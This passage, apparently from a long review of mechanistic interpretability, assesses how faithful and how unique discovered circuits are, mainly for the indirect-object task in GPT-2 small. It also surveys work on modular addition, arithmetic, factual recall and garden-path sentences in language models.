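The circuit can also fail to match the model on the sentences it was meant to explain. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the cases where the two outputs differed most. They paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 sentences containing three different names, giving a million pairs, and replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from the second sentence in each pair.

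They measured the difference as a KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the model and the circuit assign to every possible next word. It is zero when those probabilities are identical, and rises when the circuit assigns low probability to words that are likely under the model. The average for the IOI circuit was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64.

One of the worst sentences was "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The full model's first choice was "Erica", but with one of the replacement sentences, the circuit's was "them", and "Erica" was not in its top three. In six of the ten worst cases the object was a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggested that romantic objects might activate parts of the model outside the circuit that otherwise do little.

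Their explanation is possible, but in all ten cases a man gives something to a woman and the replacement sentence contains only men's names, so the circuit may be missing heads that track gender. Four of the ten sentences also involve a basketball, which doesn't seem romantic. The divergences are safer for ranking sentences than for judging how wrong the circuit was, because its first choice was the right name in two of the ten cases, which is hard to reconcile with divergences above 13.

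This test was harsher than the earlier test the circuit had passed, because the replacement sentence could differ in place and object as well as names. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept the place and object the same, the average divergence fell to 0.59. The worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average, and on the worst sentences the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or produced a name from the replacement sentence.

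The researchers defended the harsher version by pointing out that Wang and colleagues' explanation does not depend on the place or the object. If the explanation is complete, changing them outside the circuit should do no harm. The large increase in the average shows that information about the place and object reaches the output by routes the circuit leaves out.

The circuit that predicts a later year did better. Its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases, though it had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests.

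### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

If a circuit describes how the model chooses a name, it should also reproduce the model's wrong answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this on IOI in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). They generated 100,000 prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. They then ran the circuit on all 884 and on 10,000 prompts the model had answered correctly.

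Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Guessing randomly between the two names would have matched half of the model's errors. The circuit matched far fewer because it usually gave the right answer when the model did not.

This problem barely affects the usual scores because the errors are so rare. A one-line program that always outputs the name that appears once would agree with GPT-2 small on more than 99% of these prompts, yet it would reproduce none of the errors and explain nothing about the model. So close agreement on this task can mean that a circuit describes the model, or only that it solves the same problem. S2 hacking is a more extreme case, in which the circuit solves the problem better than the model does.

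The circuit agrees with the model far less often on the model's errors than on its correct answers, and little of this gap is explained by the errors being close calls, which any small inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse. Zhang and colleagues matched the errors with correct answers on which the model had been equally undecided. The circuit still agreed with the model on 95% of the matched correct answers and only 15% of the errors.

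The result depends on the ablation. When the ablation used activations from individual sentences instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%. Circuits found by automatic methods also missed most of the errors. Under mean ablation, the best of those tested reproduced 41.7%, even though some of the methods are designed to match the model's whole output rather than to favor correct answers.

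Results on other tasks were mixed. On predicting the next variable name in Python documentation, one automatically found circuit matched 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its correct answers. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a small circuit in one of Google's Gemma models matched 80% of the model's correct answers but only 54% of its errors. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find that circuit, so a shortage of them can't be the only reason for the gap.

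Zhang and colleagues next looked for the missing computation in GPT-2 small. From 3,574 possible additions to the IOI circuit, each consisting of one attention head at one kind of position, they searched for a small set that would correct the errors without making correct answers wrong. They chose 63 and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors.

| | Errors reproduced | Agreement on correct answers |
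|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original circuit with 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Similar but randomly chosen additions reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so the choice of heads mattered. The researchers also biased the original circuit towards the repeated name until it lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit had. It then reproduced only 20% of the errors, so a general bias towards wrong answers doesn't fully explain the improvement.

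The extended circuit reproduced 137 of the model's errors that the original circuit had missed. Zhang and colleagues found that the most important route to these errors went through heads already in the original circuit. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given, which changes the signal that the S-inhibition heads send. The name movers then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. When the researchers put only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

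To test whether the object was responsible, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads collected from a word such as "bone" with what they would have collected from "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. Preventing the S-inhibition heads from responding to the change undid 68 of those corrections. In a second, smaller route, five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the right name and make the name movers less likely to attend to it.

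These errors are therefore another case of known heads receiving different signals. Wang and colleagues were right that S-inhibition heads and name movers determine the choice between the two names, including in many cases where the choice is wrong. But their circuit omits part of what those heads respond to. Every sentence contains the object, but it makes little difference on average, so a search based on average performance tends to drop the heads that carry information about it.

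In a small audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a much larger effect of the object. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with four templates and eight objects of their own. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts when the object was "the keys" and on 19 of 255 with the other seven objects. They required the next word to be exactly the right name, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names, so the two studies' failure rates are not comparable.

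The audit also shows how easy it is to misidentify the cause of such a failure. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was far more active on the failed prompts, and the researchers first thought the cryptographic meaning of "keys" was disrupting the task, but removing the feature did not improve the model's performance. In five repetitions with newly generated prompts, the model failed on at least 75% of the sentences about keys each time, but this feature was the best predictor of failure only once.

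Zhang and colleagues could establish more because they altered the computation and saw the answers change. Their extended circuit improves on the original but is much larger, with 89 head-position pairs compared with 26, and it still misses a quarter of the errors. Most of the extra pairs were added to account for fewer than 1% of the prompts, even though the task is simple.

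## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

When Zhang and colleagues extended the IOI circuit to cover GPT-2 small's errors, they kept the original 26 heads, so the two versions describe one mechanism in different amounts of detail. Two circuits that both completed the sentences correctly but shared almost no components would be a bigger problem for circuit research. If a model contained hundreds of such circuits, a diagram of one would show a single route through a computation spread over much of the network, and its simplicity would come from the search method rather than the model.

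Wang and colleagues considered a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either works. Each circuit alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but an explanation that mentions only one leaves out half of what the model does. They thought training was unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, but they expected more redundancy within a narrow task like IOI, where components that do different things elsewhere may do the same thing.

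### Backup heads and self-repair

The IOI circuit's eight backup name movers, which take over when researchers ablate the name movers, are a partial example of a behaviour having more than one circuit. Before the ablation, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses and copied the second "John".

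Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. When one attention layer was ablated during factual recall, another layer partly compensated. Dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2 small.

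McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs lower the score of whichever token the model currently favours. This suggests that a model could compensate for a missing component without having any backups. If a component that raises the score of "Mary" is removed, the late MLPs lower that score by less, so it falls less than one would expect. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit should have the same effect.

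Because of self-repair, a head can contribute a lot to the model's output in normal operation and still seem unimportant when researchers ablate it. The backup heads do little copying while the name movers are intact, so self-repair isn't evidence that the model normally uses several circuits for IOI.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make a stronger claim. They argue that a single task can have many different circuits, all of them active in the normal model. To find these circuits in GPT-2 small, they gave every edge an adjustable score for whether to keep it, then trained the scores while leaving the model's weights alone. The training minimised a sum of four penalties:

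total = errors on the task + number of edges kept + performance of the edges left out + overlap with circuits already found

The last penalty is new and pushes each search away from earlier results. The researchers ran each circuit with all edges outside it set to zero, and counted an answer as correct if the right name scored above the wrong one.

Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both reached 100% accuracy on IOI. They shared 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical ones such as choosing between "herself" and "himself", the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

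Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. For IOI, the first circuit contains 3.56% of the roughly 32,500 edges they count in the model, so a random set of the same size would include about 3.56% of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, or 46. The same calculation applies to two circuits they found without the overlap penalty, using only different random starting points.

| Search | Edges in each circuit | Shared edges expected by chance | Shared edges found | Overlap expected | Overlap found |
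|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With overlap penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 46 | 96 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Without penalty | 897 and 971 | 27 | 292 | 1.5% | 18.5% |

Even when the search penalised overlap, the circuits shared twice as many edges as chance would predict. Without the penalty, they shared about 11 times as many as chance would predict. Some of this excess is unavoidable, because a working circuit needs unbroken paths from the input words to the prediction, and most randomly chosen edges are not on such a path. Still, an overlap of 4.1% is small in absolute terms, so about 92% of each circuit's edges are missing from the other.

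The two circuits overlap more in their components than in their edges. They contained 68% and 73% of the model's components, and 64% of the components in at least one circuit were in both. For random selections of the same sizes, that overlap would be about 54%. So the two circuits mostly connect the same heads and MLPs in different ways.

Chen and colleagues also ran the penalised search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and they concluded that the searches were not converging on a common core. But this number cannot rise as runs are added, and it stopped falling after the sixteenth. Twenty random sets of edges, each the same size as these circuits, would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. Together they would cover about 14,300 edges, whereas the 20 circuits covered 7,382. The circuits were therefore concentrated in the same part of the network, though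 they rarely contained the same edges within it.

### A circuit with three edges

When Chen and colleagues ablated everything except the 11 common edges, the model still produced the right name more than 90% of the time. They then searched those edges for the smallest circuit that worked and found one with three edges and an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output.

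This result is strange because head 10.7 is the negative name mover that McDougall and colleagues studied, and in the intact model it lowers the score of the right answer. It probably helps in the three-edge circuit because the ablation has removed the inputs to its queries and keys. Without them, the head should attend equally to every word in the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" about twice as much, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

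This explanation is inferred from the edges the circuit keeps and still needs to be confirmed by experiment. Nainani and colleagues' prompts would be a good test. When both names appear twice, the three-edge circuit should have little preference between them, and when "Mary" appears three times, it should choose "John". The full model still favours "Mary" in both cases. If the explanation is right, the circuit is part of GPT-2 small but solves IOI by a method that the full model does not use.

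Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. When they searched separately on ABBA and BABA sentences, they found sparse circuits that worked well without the edges. Searches that excluded the edges without separating the sentence types found no circuit above 80% accuracy, and removing the edges from their earlier circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing.

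Splitting the sentences this way also makes the task easier. A circuit for ABBA sentences can always output the first name, and one for BABA sentences can always output the second, without detecting which name is repeated. So the result doesn't show that a circuit can detect the repetition without these edges.

In the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when the researchers ablated any one of the three edges, but fell to about 31%, well below chance, when they ablated any two. The edges form a single chain, and ablating one already breaks it, so the chain alone cannot explain why ablating a second lowers accuracy so much.

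### Does the intact model use these circuits?

A search that can turn 32,500 edges on or off might assemble a working circuit from parts that do something else in the intact model. Every edge, including those in all of these circuits, carries some information in a normal run. But a component may behave differently once the search has removed most of its inputs, as head 10.7 probably does.

The results for the leftover edges also count against the idea that the full model runs the two large circuits side by side, each able to do the task if the other fails. When Chen and colleagues ablated the first circuit in the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. If the two were independent, like the duplicates that Wang and colleagues imagined, the second should still have been able to do the task. Both may depend on a few of the edges they share,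 or the second may work only when the search has removed other edges that would interfere with it.

The number of circuits a search finds also depends on how strict the test is. Chen and colleagues repeated their searches with other methods, including edge pruning. With edge pruning, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6.4% when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. They attribute the rise to edges that help reproduce the whole output but are not needed for the task. One would also expect a rise if many of the circuits that pass the easier test do not work as the model does.

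The choice of ablation also affects how much the circuits vary. The researchers ran an older method, ACDC, several times, changing only the order in which it examined the attention heads within each layer. With zero ablation, the circuits shared 302 of the 6,951 edges that appeared in at least one run, or 4%. When the researchers used activations from altered prompts instead, the circuits shared 174 of 608 edges, or 29%. Wang and colleagues had avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and gave them noisy results. But most edges still weren't shared when the researchers used altered prompts, so zero ablation doesn't account for all of the variation.

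Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights would be a useful control. If it found accurate IOI circuits there, finding many in the trained model would be weak evidence of what training produced. Researchers could also check whether the heads in each circuit attend to the same words in isolation as in the full model.

Even if most of these circuits turn out to be products of the search, they still pass common tests, since they are small and accurate and the model fails without them. Passing those tests is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is the one the model uses. Wang and colleagues had other evidence for their circuit. They observed the attention patterns of many of its heads in the intact model and checked separately that the name movers copy names.

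### An explanation from superposition

Chen and colleagues attribute the variety of circuits to superposition, in the sense that many components add their contributions to the same residual stream. If only the total matters, different sets of contributions can produce nearly the same result. There are also far more possible sets than distinguishable results. For example, there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 edges from 30, so if researchers can distinguish only a million outputs, at least one output must come from 31 or more sets. If enough sets produce the same output, at least two of them must have little overlap.

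The argument is sound, but it guarantees only that two circuits match each other, and neither might reproduce the model's answers. To conclude that both do, Chen and colleagues assume that each circuit's output stays close to the full model's. They also assume that the effects of edges add up almost linearly, which is doubtful when a search removes 97% of the edges. The guarantee also weakens as test prompts are added, because the number of distinguishable results grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof shows how a model could have many circuits for one task, but the experiments have to show whether GPT-2 small does.

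### Networks small enough to search completely

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. An explanation of a network is likewise identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

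Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network can do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

The researchers ran each possible circuit alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for activations that corresponded to their steps. They found perfect matches for both procedures, meaning that changing the activations changed the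 output as expected under that procedure.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one unimportant connection. But as Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of their networks had only one. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

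Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which do many things with the same components, are less ambiguous. But language models are also vastly larger, and in a network somewhat bigger than the logic-gate ones, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very unlike language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

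### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. A researcher who wants to predict or change a model's output may not care which of several equally accurate circuits they use.

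A dispute about "interpretability illusions" concerned the same issue. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a network's activations can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. An explanation based on that experiment would misdescribe how the network usually works. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) judged the evidence for this in real language models, including an experiment on IOI, to be weak. It added that a confirmed case would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure" rather than a worrying illusion.

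That view is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model. It is less helpful for deciding whether the famous circuits are typical, which depends on what networks normally compute. Activating a dormant pathway could change a model's answer even if that pathway played no part in producing the original answer.

A circuit can reveal something about a task even if it isn't the only one that can perform it. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that circuits for arithmetic overlapped little with those for grammar and did poorly on grammatical tasks, while related arithmetic tasks had more similar circuits. This grouping by subject was broadly stable across five models, and it would not be expected if searches chose arbitrarily among many unrelated circuits.

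The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. With one search method, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components overlapped by at least 62% between any two tasks in Google's Gemma 2 models, and those for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. Circuits made of individual neurons overlapped by at most 19%, except between two closely related sets of questions. So two unrelated behaviours can share the same set of heads and MLPs, even though very different sets of edges can produce a single behaviour.

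## What do less tidy behaviours look like inside a model?

Choosing between two names has a short solution, but researchers have needed far more than the original 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small does it. A tiny network trained only on sums is tidier, since its whole procedure fits in an equation. Recalling facts and answering exam questions are much messier, and researchers studying them have often ended up with thousands of unlabelled connections or given up on part of the problem.

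### Modular addition

The most complete explanation of a trained transformer is of one that adds numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 is 7. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained this one-layer transformer and worked out its procedure from the weights in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

The network places each number on a circle by turning it into an angle, *wa* for the number *a* and *wb* for *b*. It then combines the two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

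cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. On a single circle, some wrong answers lie close to the right one and score almost as well. The network therefore uses five circles with different values of *w*, and only the right answer scores highest on all of them.

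The sum of these five waves accounted for about 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Most, but not all, of the MLP neurons fitted this account closely. *Case Studies*, an unsigned online review of well-known interpretability claims, treats this as the upper limit of full understanding, but only for a toy model. The network had one task and one layer, so the researchers did not have to separate the mechanism from anything else.

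Similar networks do not all use this procedure. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained many of them for *The Clock and the Pizza*, also published in 2023, and found a second algorithm. The original "Clock" algorithm multiplies sines and cosines, as in the identity above. The "Pizza" algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)]

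The line from the centre through this point depends only on *a* + *b*, so the network can read the answer from it. But the point's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and carries no information, so the network must rely on its other circles. This makes it less confident about some pairs of numbers than others, which helps researchers distinguish the two algorithms.

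Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned. Some networks ran two algorithms at once, and others used more complicated procedures. So even a nearly complete explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same sums.

### Ordinary arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several language models do it. They first used activation patching to find the heads and MLPs involved, then examined individual neurons. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

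Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the sum. One might fire when the answer is between 150 and 180 and raise the scores of all the numbers in that range, while another might fire when the answer ends in 8. None of them can do the sum alone, but more of them raise the score of the right answer than of any other number. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". When they ablated the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum, accuracy fell much further than when they ablated as many other important neurons.

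Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a neater account the following year in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They proposed that the models add numbers with a version of the Clock algorithm, by turning the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*. Replacing activations with points on the fitted helix preserved much of the models' performance. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not establish exactly how the MLPs produce the helix for *a* + *b*, which is the step that does the adding.

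The two accounts may partly describe the same computation. A neuron that fires when the answer ends in 8 responds to every tenth number, as it would if it read from the circle of period 10. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. This method is easier to describe than a collection of unrelated rules, but it differs from the one children learn, which is to add the ones and carry into the tens.

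*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested directly whether language models have a variable for the carry in addition. The test pairs a sum with a carry, such as 17 + 25, with one without, such as 30 + 47. If some set of features records the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. With the best method and layer, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in only 66% of tests. The best result for Gemma 2 2B was 46%, and the researchers judged its results no better than chance. They concluded that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form their methods cannot detect.

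A related task shows how much the apparent tidiness depends on the method. An earlier study had found that when GPT-2 small predicts a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", some neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the analysis with a trained replacement for the MLPs, which had 589,824 features and was similar to the one Lindsey and colleagues used.

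Some of the most influential features had no clear dependence on the starting year. One raised the scores of large numbers in general, so it could raise the score of 62 even when the war began in 90. Another was active only for starting years between 06 and 14, and raised the scores of endings from 10 to about 30. The result looks more like a collection of rules for different ranges than a general comparison of two numbers. However, Goodfire selected the features from one prompt and discussed a hand-picked subset. The replacement also had a token accuracy of only 59%, so it may have introduced some of the untidiness.

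### Factual recall

No rule connects an athlete's name to a sport. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Neel Nanda and three colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out how a model stores such facts. They studied Pythia-2.8B, using about 1,500 athletes from basketball, baseball and American football. Miller and colleagues later tested the resulting circuit in the same model.

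The team made good progress on the steps before and after the model retrieves facts about the athlete. The first layers combine the tokens of the name. The next few MLPs retrieve the facts, and the sport is then available as a direction in the residual stream at the last token of the name. Later attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt. This narrowed the difficult part to retrieval, which spans five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total.

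They could not explain how those neurons turn a name into a sport, although they found some that individually helped to identify one. Their experiments counted against the hypothesis that each relevant neuron recognises a combination of tokens, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and adds the associated facts in a single step. They also considered a two-stage process, in which early MLPs give each name a distinctive code and later MLPs look it up, but the evidence only partly supported a clean division between the stages.

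The team argued that there might be no shorter explanation. Modular addition has intermediate steps because the same rule applies to every pair of numbers. But knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's, so a full description of the lookup may have to be nearly as long as the list of facts. They suggested that researchers could treat these layers as a lookup table and study their inputs and outputs. This is a reasonable way to continue work on the rest of the model, but it doesn't describe the mechanism behind a very common behaviour.

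In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found that models answer factual questions by adding up several partial contributions. When a model is asked which country a monument is in, some attention heads raise the scores of many things associated with the monument and others raise the scores of countries in general, so the correct country gets support from both.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge of a city can be separated into its country, continent and language. They swapped the features for one of these between prompts and checked whether the others stayed the same. With the best method, Gemma 2 2B gave the predicted answer 57% to 75% of the time on average, depending on the attribute, compared with 46% to 49% when they swapped the whole activation. This is evidence that the model stores these facts in partly separable form, but it does not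 explain how the model retrieves them from the city's name.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

A model may use grammatical rules alongside much cruder cues. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards one structure and then turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if the next word is "was".

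They kept the sparse autoencoder features whose estimated effect on the model's choice between two such continuations exceeded a threshold. They then examined every feature in the circuits by hand.

| Model | Example of the ambiguity | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
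| Gemma 2 2B | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

A perfect score is 1. The circuit that scored 3.48 had a preference about three and a half times as strong as the full model's, probably because it left out many features that weaken that preference. The circuit that scored 0.07 recovered almost none of the preference. The test was also lenient, since the researchers left all the features in the earliest layers active whether or not they belonged to the circuit. To approach a score of 1, they needed many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and thousands in Gemma, too many to read by hand.

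Most of the early-layer features that the researchers could interpret detected a single word, and even a detector for "the" influenced which reading the model preferred. Later layers had features for grammatical subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. The analysis excluded features that fired almost everywhere or seemingly at random.

The grammatical features still mattered. In Pythia-70m, Hanna and Mueller switched the subject detectors on and the object detectors off, and the model's preferred reading of sentences like the politician example reversed. The corresponding change also worked on sentences like the guitarist example, and both results held on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each type. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. A circuit can therefore contain features that control a behaviour even when it leaves much of that behaviour unexplained.

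The researchers also asked Gemma questions about the sentences it had read. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", they asked whether the boy fed the chicken. The features that influenced its answer barely overlapped with those that had influenced its reading, with 0% overlap for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other. Many of the answer features simply favoured "Yes" or "No", including some that were active on phrases such as "Certainly". Someone who had studied only the grammatical features would have expected the model to use them to answer the question too.

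### Behaviours that nobody picked for their neatness

Researchers chose all of the behaviours above, often because they had a hypothesis about them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues tried to avoid choosing behaviours themselves. They automatically grouped Pythia-70m's predictions on ordinary text by how the model seemed to make them, then searched for a circuit for each group, which produced thousands of circuits. The examples they examined included continuing a numbered sequence and predicting "to" before an infinitive.

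These examples show that the procedure can find behaviours a person would recognise. However, Marks and colleagues left systematic evaluation of the groups and their circuits as an open problem. We could learn a lot about what is typical from thousands of circuits if we knew how many were faithful and how many a person could understand. Without those counts, the circuits mainly show that researchers can run the search at scale.

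In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) started from individual questions instead of groups. They wanted to explain why a model gives a particular answer to a single question, such as a four-option medical exam question. Many of their questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

The usual measure of faithfulness often broke down on these questions. It compares the circuit's score with the model's scores on the original question and on a version without the key information, and it assumes that the model does worse on the second. For one marketing question, the model favoured the right answer more strongly after the researchers removed that information. They therefore used a measure that penalises any departure from the model's behaviour:

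faithfulness = 1 − |model's score − circuit's score| / |model's score − score on the altered question|

If the result is below zero, they count it as zero.

A standard search did poorly even with this measure. On astronomy questions in a small Llama model, it needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the total, to do better than edges picked at random. Wu and Barez attributed most of the problem to the search, so that figure may overstate how much of the model these questions involve. The search had failed to find a faithful circuit for one IOI sentence, yet it found small ones for paraphrases of it. They developed a method that samples several candidate circuits and keeps the best. With 1.3% of the edges, it recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question on average.

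This is good evidence that the behaviour is less diffuse than the earlier figure of 26% suggested. But 1.3% of this model is about 5,000 edges, which nobody has labelled, and they leave 40% of the performance unexplained. Keeping the best of many attempts also increases the risk that the chosen edges do not work as the full model does, a problem familiar from the many circuits for IOI.

Mueller and colleagues deliberately compared two extensively studied tasks, IOI and arithmetic, with two kinds of multiple-choice question that researchers had largely neglected. They tested all four under the same conditions. The simpler kind of question states the answer in the prompt, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The other kind consists of school science questions. For each task, they found circuits of many sizes and measured the average gap between the circuits' performance and the model's,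 so zero is the best score. The table gives the result of the best method for each task.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | not tested |
| Colour stated in the prompt | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Easier science questions | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Harder science questions | 0.18 | not tested |

Randomly chosen edges scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so the circuits for science questions were much better than chance. In Llama, the science circuits were clearly worse than those for the two well-studied tasks, but in Gemma the difference was small. The questions with the colour in the prompt were as hard to account for in Llama as the easier science questions, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the multiple-choice format rather than the science.

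A circuit with a low score may still be large or poorly understood. The score is an average over every circuit size up to the whole model, and circuits with more than a tenth of the edges make up 90% of that range. Locating the components of a computation is also much easier than working out its algorithm. For example, arithmetic scored 0.00 in Llama, but the same researchers found only faint signs of the carry there.

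The science circuits also cover only part of the task of answering a science question. The researchers ablated edges by substituting activations from altered prompts, but for science questions these prompts changed only the order of the options or their labels. The question and the possible answers stayed the same, so much of the information about how a tiger gets its stripes could survive the ablation. The test is better at finding the components that turn a chosen answer into a letter than the ones that determine which answer is right.

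That last step is fairly tidy. In a separate experiment on the easier science questions, Mueller and colleagues found evidence that the models first represent the position of the right answer and then retrieve its letter. When they swapped the position features between prompts, Gemma gave the predicted letter in up to 88% of cases and Llama in up to 84%. They treat everything before this step as a lookup table, much as the factual recall team had proposed for athletes. A messy behaviour can therefore have a clean final stage, and researchers who study only that stage may think the whole behaviour is cleaner than it is.

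*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined whether a model uses the same parts for different examples of a task. It covered six tasks, including IOI, addition and the science questions, in five models. Each example's circuit was the 10% of units with the greatest estimated influence. When the units were whole heads and MLPs, a median of 89% of the units in each circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples, compared with 4% when the units were individual MLP neurons.

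The shared components were not specific to the task, however. With the same search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more on average than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred between examples. For most of these tasks, neither kind of unit gave a circuit that was both stable across examples and specific to the task. The famous attention-head circuits would be unusual if they had both properties, though the comparison is imperfect because whole MLPs dominated many of the circuits in this study, and Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of theirs.

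### Do harder tasks have larger circuits?

If harder tasks have larger circuits, studying simple tasks would have misled researchers about how compact circuits are. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit for factual questions had 4,891 edges and preserved 85% of the behaviour, while the circuit for choosing a plausible ending to a passage had 18,456 edges and preserved only 74%. The paper also reports that circuits for natural-language tasks were larger than those for algorithmic tasks and less clearly divided into separate groups of components.

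The comparison would be more convincing if every circuit had to preserve the same share of the behaviour. The larger circuits preserved less, so requiring an equal share would probably widen the gap in size, but we don't know by how much. The tasks also differ in length, wording and number of plausible answers, any of which could affect circuit size.

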